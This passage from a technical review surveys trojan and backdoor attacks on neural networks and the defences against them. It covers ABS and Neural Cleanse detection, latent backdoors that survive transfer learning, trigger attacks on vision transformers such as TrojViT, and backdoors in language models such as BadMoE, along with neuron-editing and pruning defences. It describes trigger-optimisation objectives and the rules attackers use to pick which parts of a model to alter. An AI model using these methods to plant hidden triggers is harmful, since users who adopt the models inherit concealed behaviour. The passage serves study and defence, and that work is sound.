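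Liu, Lee and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse failed on all three networks, but the comparison is harsher on Neural Cleanse than it looks. On the face networks, they stopped it after 96 hours without a result, while its developers had found both trojans using a shortcut. The age network is better evidence for ABS, because Neural Cleanse had a detection rate of 0% on it even with all the training images.

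### Where ABS can fail

The tests covered 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, which were easy to tell apart in most cases. The hardest cases were two designs trained on CIFAR-10, where patterns for some clean networks changed the classification of 80% of the images. Some of these patterns resembled antlers and caused the networks to classify other pictures as deer. The networks had learned to associate antlers with deer, and adding antlers could override everything else in the image.

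Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from the Caffe Model Zoo without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. In one age classifier, a small pattern made the network assign 88% of test faces to the range 25 to 32. The next-highest score among the 15 age classifiers was 57%. They call this network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", because the scan couldn't distinguish tampering from a fault. Liu's dissertation later added a method for distinguishing the features of complex planted triggers from natural ones.

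ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to produce the target label, that each target has one trigger, and that the trigger works on inputs of every kind. An attacker who knows this can try to spread the implant over many neurons. Liu, Lee and colleagues tried three such attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. ABS still found every trojan, but only after they increased the number of candidates from 10 to 40. They stopped strengthening an attack once it had lowered clean accuracy by more than 3 points, so an attacker willing to accept a larger drop might have had more success. However, TrojanNN's results with every neuron in a layer of VGG-FACE suggest that spreading the attack can lower clean accuracy considerably.

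If a defender does not have even one image per label, ABS can use inputs recovered from the network, as the attack does. In a test on 23 trojaned networks, 20 still scored at least 80%. The recovered inputs made the scan harder because they excite their own labels much more strongly than real images do.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, object that ABS has to search every neuron and requires each label's score to change in straight-line segments as a neuron's activation changes. They propose two other detectors. The first needs one image per label and checks whether a pattern computed for many images together affects the network in the same way as patterns computed for individual images. The second needs no data. It alters random noise to maximise the response of internal neurons, which in a trojaned network can bring out the trigger.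 Both had an average detection score of 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of trojaned and clean networks and 0.5 means guessing. The tests used networks trained on poisoned data, so they don't establish how well the detectors work on TrojanNN.

### Where detection stands in 2026

The broadest evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Two of the TrojanNN researchers, Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma, took part. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways to find a trojan in a finished network.

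Weight analysis is a fast method that looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the network. It works best on small networks when the defender has others to compare them with. In large networks, the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse and ABS, takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the networks grew.

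TrojAI's researchers found that networks often develop "natural trojans", like the antlers, by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger. Finding a pattern that forces one label is therefore good evidence that the network is unsafe, but weaker evidence that somebody tampered with it.

Detectors also transfer poorly between kinds of network. Methods developed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took substantial work. Detection in large language models remains unsolved. Scanning a model's file also can't reveal a change that an attacker makes later in the computer's memory, as in the OneFlip attack.

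Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about removal. They consider removing a trojan completely without harming the network's normal performance an unsolved problem, and they warn that weaknesses may remain after treatment. The 0% that the Neural Cleanse researchers measured on the watermark network does not contradict this, because it covers only the trigger they tested. TrojanNN networks respond to a range of patterns, so some others might still work.

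### Adapting the network to a new task

Many users retrain a downloaded network to use it for a different task. In transfer learning, they keep most of its layers, replace the last one and train the new layer on their own data. This removes the target label along with the old output layer, but the layers they keep may still contain part of the attacker's changes.

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving stamped faces to the gender classifiers that they had adapted from the age network:

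| Starting network | Accuracy on unstamped faces | Accuracy on stamped faces |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Trojaned | 76.2% | 56.0% |

Much of the implant survived the adaptation, since the stamp lowered accuracy by 20.2 points in the network adapted from the trojaned version, compared with 1.9 points in the other.

The attacker no longer chooses the answer, however. With two labels, 56% accuracy is close to guessing, but Liu and colleagues don't report which errors the network made. If the trigger made it classify almost every face as a woman, accuracy would be close to the share of women in the test, and the attacker would have gained a new, fairly reliable target by luck. If the errors went in both directions, the trigger only made the network less accurate.

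The result may also depend on which layer the attacker chose. In the age network, the implant started at the third convolutional layer and could extend over many later ones, so replacing the last layer removed only the final part of the implant. In the face attack, the attacker retrains only FC7 and FC8, so a user who replaces FC8 discards one of the two altered layers.

### Training every layer

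Later attackers designed implants for networks that they expected users to adapt. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019) altered the convolutional layers of VGG16, which many people reuse to extract general features from images. The layers were trained together with a second network that generates triggers. For example, the second network turns a picture of a guinea pig into a small pattern that should make the altered network treat any image stamped with it as a guinea pig. The attacker can therefore choose a target after the user has adapted the network, even if the original network had no label for that target. Unlike TrojanNN, this attack requires the original training data.

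Ji and colleagues adapted the altered network to classify five kinds of flower. When they trained only the new classifier, its clean accuracy was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% for one built on a clean network. The trigger made the altered network output the chosen flower 38.15% of the time, compared with 3.14% for the same kind of trigger on the clean network.

They then trained the convolutional layers as well. Clean accuracy rose to 95.24%, and the trigger's success rate fell to 18.20%. That is less than half the earlier rate but still almost six times the rate on the clean network. Training these layers with larger steps removed the trojan but also lowered clean accuracy. The user can measure only clean accuracy, so would naturally choose the smaller steps, which leave part of the trojan in place.

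TrojanNN's implant was much easier to remove in the Neural Cleanse tests, where a single pass over ordinary photographs reduced its success to 10.9% or less. The comparison is only rough, because those tests used the network's original task and far more data. But it suggests that an attacker with real training data can make an implant that lasts longer.

### Backdoors that adaptation activates

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), who had all worked on Neural Cleanse, went further in *Regula Sub-rosa* with what they call a latent backdoor. It does nothing in the network the attacker publishes, but becomes active when a user adds the target as a new label. For example, an attacker could prepare a face recognition network to represent stamped faces internally much as it represents Elon Musk's face, even though Musk isn't among its labels. If a company later adapts the network to recognise a group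 of people that includes him, the backdoor starts to work.

TrojanNN leaves the early layers alone and stores its implant in the later ones, which adaptation replaces or changes. A latent backdoor is stored in the early layers, which users normally freeze. The attacker first computes a trigger that makes stamped images produce features similar to the target's at some internal layer K. The attacker then retrains the network to minimise

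ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · D(F_K(x + trigger), φ)

The first term preserves the network's normal outputs. F_K(x + trigger) is the output of layer K for a stamped image, φ is that layer's average output for clean pictures of the target, and D measures the difference between the two. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which has no label for the target.

Suppose pictures of the target produce features close to (4, 9) at layer K, and a stamped picture of anybody produces (4.1, 8.9). The later layers receive almost the same numbers in both cases, no matter how the user trains them. If they learn to recognise the target, they will almost certainly identify the stamped picture as the target too.

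Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with 3 to 50 pictures of the target:

| New task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, from altered network | Clean accuracy, from clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

They describe the accuracies as comparable, which is true of three tasks, but on faces the error rate more than tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. With only one picture of the target, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces.

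The attack needed a computed trigger, as TrojanNN does when the attacker can't train freely. On traffic signs, each of 100 random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time, while the computed trigger succeeded 100% of the time.

Scanning the published network label by label can't find a latent backdoor, because the target label doesn't exist yet. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues tried, only training several layers during adaptation disrupted the backdoor, and this may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Many users won't do this by default, since tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer. The attacker can also publish the network with instructions on which layers to freeze.

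## Does the method carry over to transformers and language models?

Most leading models for images and text are now transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as image patches or tokens (words and word fragments), and represents each piece as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads pass information between the pieces, and then a feed-forward network processes each piece separately.

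The feed-forward networks contain neurons with incoming weights, so an attacker can still rank them by TrojanNN's rule. Two other steps depend on the kind of input and output:

| TrojanNN's step | Transformer that classifies images | Transformer that generates text |
|---|---|---|
| Select a neuron by its weights | Works | Works |
| Compute the trigger by gradient descent | Works | The result may not be a word |
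| Recover one input per label | Works, but slow with many labels | There is no short list of labels |
| Retrain the later layers | Works | Works, but needs other training data |

### Words are not pixels

The method already had difficulty with text in the original study. The trigger for the sentence network replaced five of the 64 input words and worked about nine times out of ten. Liu and colleagues' code converts each word into a vector of 300 numbers, using a pre-trained table called word2vec, before passing it to the network. Gradient descent can adjust those numbers freely, but the resulting vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. The paper doesn't explain how the search found five real words.

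Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, a neuron has weights (2, −1), and the search starts from the word "table" at (1, 1), where the activation is 1. Following the gradient to an activation of 10 leads to (4.6, −0.8). No word has that vector, and the nearest is "river" at (4, 2), with an activation of 6. "Copper", at (2, −3), is further away but has an activation of 7, so choosing the nearest word doesn't give the highest activation. With an image, the attacker only has to round each colour value to a whole number between 0 and 255, which hardly changes the activation.

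The attacker can test real words instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers. Defenders who try to reconstruct a trigger have the same problem. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, point out that discrete tokens make triggers harder to isolate with gradients.

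### A generator has no short list of labels

TrojanNN preserves a classifier's behaviour by recovering an input for each label. The sentence network has two labels, while a language model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. An attacker could treat every token as a label, but this would preserve very little of the model's behaviour. An input recovered for the token "the" is only one context in which "the" comes next, and the model is useful for continuing a huge variety of texts.

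Attackers can retrain on ordinary text instead. Public text is plentiful, so lacking the original training data is usually a smaller obstacle than it was for face recognition. Specialised models, such as those for clinical notes, may be an exception.

### Triggers that attract attention

Both steps remain possible on image transformers. *DBIA* estimates that TrojanNN would take 83,247 seconds, or about 23 hours, on a network with 1,000 labels, with nearly all of that time spent recovering images. DBIA's own attack would take 166 seconds because it uses unrelated photographs instead.

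*DBIA* keeps TrojanNN's rule of choosing the neurons with the largest sum of absolute weights, but uses it only to decide which neurons to retrain. It computes the trigger for the attention heads. Each piece of the image gives every piece a score, and softmax turns these scores into shares of attention:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) · V

Q and K produce the scores, D is the length of their vectors, and V holds the information that the heads pass on. Three patches that each have a score of 1 get a third of the attention each, but if a trigger raises one patch's score to 4, that patch gets 91%. *DBIA* adjusts the trigger's pixels until the last layer's attention is as close as possible to 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Across three kinds of transformer, the attack succeeded 91.61% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.52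 percentage points.

### TrojViT

Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022), in *TrojViT*, use gradients to choose where the trigger goes. For each patch i, the attacker adds up how strongly its pixels affect the loss for the target label:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |∂L/∂x(i,j)|

The trigger then occupies the patches with the highest totals, which need not be adjacent. TrojViT selects the mask without choosing an internal neuron, whereas TrojanNN starts with a mask and selects a neuron, ignoring the mask's position.

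Gradient descent then fills the selected patches by minimising

L(target) + λ · Σ L(attention)

The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the target label, and the second falls as the trigger patches receive more total attention across the layers. When the two gradients conflict, the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that opposes the target label.

Finally, the attacker retrains weights in the last attention layer and the classification layer on stamped and unstamped images. The attacker resets weights that barely change to their original values, which keeps the number of altered weights small.

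Zheng and colleagues compared attacks on DeiT-small, a transformer with 22 million weights and a clean accuracy of 79.47% on ImageNet. Every trigger covered nine patches, or 4.59% of the image:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 68.96% | 94.69% | 384 |
| ProFlip | 70.54% | 95.87% | 320 |
| *DBIA* | 78.32% | 97.38% | about 440,000 |
| TrojViT | 79.19% | 99.96% | 213 |

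A version with only 84 changed weights still succeeded 99.64% of the time.

TBT's loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, a run with an ordinary square trigger has the same success rate and number of changed weights as TBT, but its clean accuracy is 74.96%. Spreading the trigger over the most influential patches raised this to 77.49%, and adding the attention term raised it to 79.23%.

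Part of TrojViT's success doesn't depend on the implant. Its trigger produced the target label for 31.23% of images on the unaltered DeiT-small, while the other attacks' triggers did so for less than 0.1%. TrojViT's trigger is therefore partly an adversarial perturbation, as one would expect from a search that directly optimizes for the target label. On the three largest networks, the trigger alone worked only 6% to 7% of the time, but the full attack still succeeded about 99% of the time, so most of its success on those networks depended on the changed weights.

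Zheng and colleagues also argue that transformers are unusually sensitive to the trigger's position. Moving a square trigger changed its success rate from 89.6% to 94.7%. But position mattered even more for TBT's trigger on a convolutional network, so this sensitivity isn't specific to transformers.

TrojViT needs no training data, but it uses 384 real images from the test set, while TrojanNN needs no real images. OneFlip, which also worked on a vision transformer, needs clean samples too. TrojViT shows that computed triggers work well on transformers, but because it uses real images, it doesn't test whether inputs recovered from a transformer are good enough to retrain it.

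### Choosing parts of a language model

Most attacks on language models choose the trigger first. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), the attacker picks any words, combines them with "and", "or" or "xor", and uses a second model to write natural sentences around them. *TrojText* (Lou, Liu and Feng, 2023) uses a sentence structure as the trigger, then ranks the model's weights to choose which ones to change. *MEGen* (2024) computes a trigger word, but selects it to be inconspicuous in the surrounding text rather than to excite a particular neuron.

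Fixed triggers can make detection easier. Reese and colleagues report that in one round of the TrojAI programme, language models given the first token of a trigger phrase would often complete the rest.

*BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to TrojanNN, because it chooses internal parts and then computes a trigger for them. It attacks mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The attack runs 200 clean examples through the model and chooses the two experts that the router uses least. With all weights frozen, it searches for two tokens that make the router select these experts. It then fine-tunes the chosen experts and the attention modules on task data, with the trigger in 1% of the examples.

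The trigger's role is similar to its role in TrojanNN, where a neuron's effect is its activation times a weight. In *BadMoE*, the direct effect of altering the experts is limited by

change in the layer's output ≤ m · Γ

Here m is the share of the router's weight that goes to the chosen experts, and Γ is the largest change in any of their outputs. If Γ is 10, a share of 5% allows a change of at most 0.5, while a share of 90% allows up to 9.

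*BadMoE*, however, uses nearly the opposite selection rule. TrojanNN picks the best-connected neuron because the trigger must be able to excite it, whereas *BadMoE* picks experts that ordinary inputs rarely reach, so that altering them does little harm to ordinary behaviour.

The attack made Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, classify 99.8% of negative film-review sentences as positive. Clean accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 97.4% after clean fine-tuning. The attack was much less reliable at forcing the model to label a tweet's emotion as "anger", with 61.6% success.

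Wang and colleagues also tested whether computing the trigger was worthwhile. They compared their computed triggers with the fixed phrase "Bad Magic" on a task where the trigger makes the model insult the user. The last two columns give the loss after ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text unnatural:

| Model and experts altered | Success, fixed | Success, computed | Points lost to filter, fixed | Points lost to filter, computed |
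|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, chosen experts | 96.2% | 97.8% | 61.5 | 1.0 |
| Mixtral, all experts | 98.0% | 96.3% | 60.3 | 3.0 |
| OLMoE, chosen experts | 94.8% | 99.5% | 56.5 | 18.5 |
| OLMoE, all experts | 100% | 99.8% | 60.0 | 17.3 |

Without the filter, computing the trigger helped by at most five points, and a fixed phrase was slightly better when the attacker could alter every expert. Lv and colleagues found much the same with large triggers on images. The computed trigger's main advantage was getting past the filter. This advantage may have little to do with the experts, because the search also penalises unnatural wording.

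A word may be an easier trigger to learn than a logo. Each token has its own vector, so the model can distinguish it from other tokens at the first layer, whereas an image network has to detect a logo from many pixels that also vary with the background.

### What a planted trigger uses inside a model

Liu and colleagues argue that a computed trigger is easier to implant than an arbitrary one because it uses features the network already has. A 2026 study of Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, is relevant to part of this argument.

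Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during the models' initial training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in this switch. For each head, they gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin phrase, replaced the head's output with its average output after the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became.

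They then looked for the heads that normally encode the output language. This time there was no trigger, and they replaced a head's output on an English passage with its average on passages in the other language. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect in each test and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two sets:

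J = shared / (20 − shared)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Random choice would give less than 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five heads were shared for French and six for German.

Removing the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German continuations, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways of producing it.

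These results support the idea that a backdoor can reuse existing parts of a model, but only for producing the behaviour. The models could already write French, so the trigger only had to activate that ability. Recognising the Latin phrase is a separate step that the models had to learn in training, and it happens in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In TrojanNN, by contrast, an existing feature responds to the trigger, and retraining links that feature to the target label.

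The study also doesn't compare how hard the two kinds of trigger are to plant. Its triggers were fixed phrases, the kind TrojanNN avoids, and they worked. *BadMoE*'s comparison is more direct evidence and suggests that existing features offer little advantage when the attacker can fine-tune on suitable data.

Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In the small models studied in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), replacing the output of any feed-forward network with its average removed the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues compare only heads, so the feed-forward networks in Gaperon could contain something new. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

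Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found another kind of reuse in trojaned sentiment classifiers. An attention head that concentrated on "brilliant" in an ordinary review concentrated instead on the trigger word "entirely" when it was present. Here, too, the attacker had chosen the trigger in advance.

### Small edits, and how to find them

In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues, all at Microsoft, report implanting triggered behaviour in language models by editing fewer than ten neurons. They also tested a defence, a detector built by an AI agent that examines a model's weights and doesn't need a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others.

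That false-positive rate would be a problem for a large model-sharing site. If 10 of 10,000 models had been edited, the detector would flag about nine of them, along with about 970 unedited ones. It could still narrow down which models to inspect more closely. Neural Cleanse and similar detectors for image classifiers search for a pattern that forces a fixed label, and a text generator has no such label to test.

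Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the original its publisher says it came from, if that original is available. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while an edit of this kind makes large changes to a few. They also advise limiting what a model can do without approval, because a model that passes an audit may still respond to a trigger the audit didn't test.

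Removal has had some success with other implants. Li, Han and colleagues disabled 0.1% of the neurons in six language models, which cut the success of the attacks they tested by more than 95% while preserving 97% of normal performance on average. They also found that inputs other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour, as with TrojanNN's image networks, so testing only that trigger after removal isn't enough.
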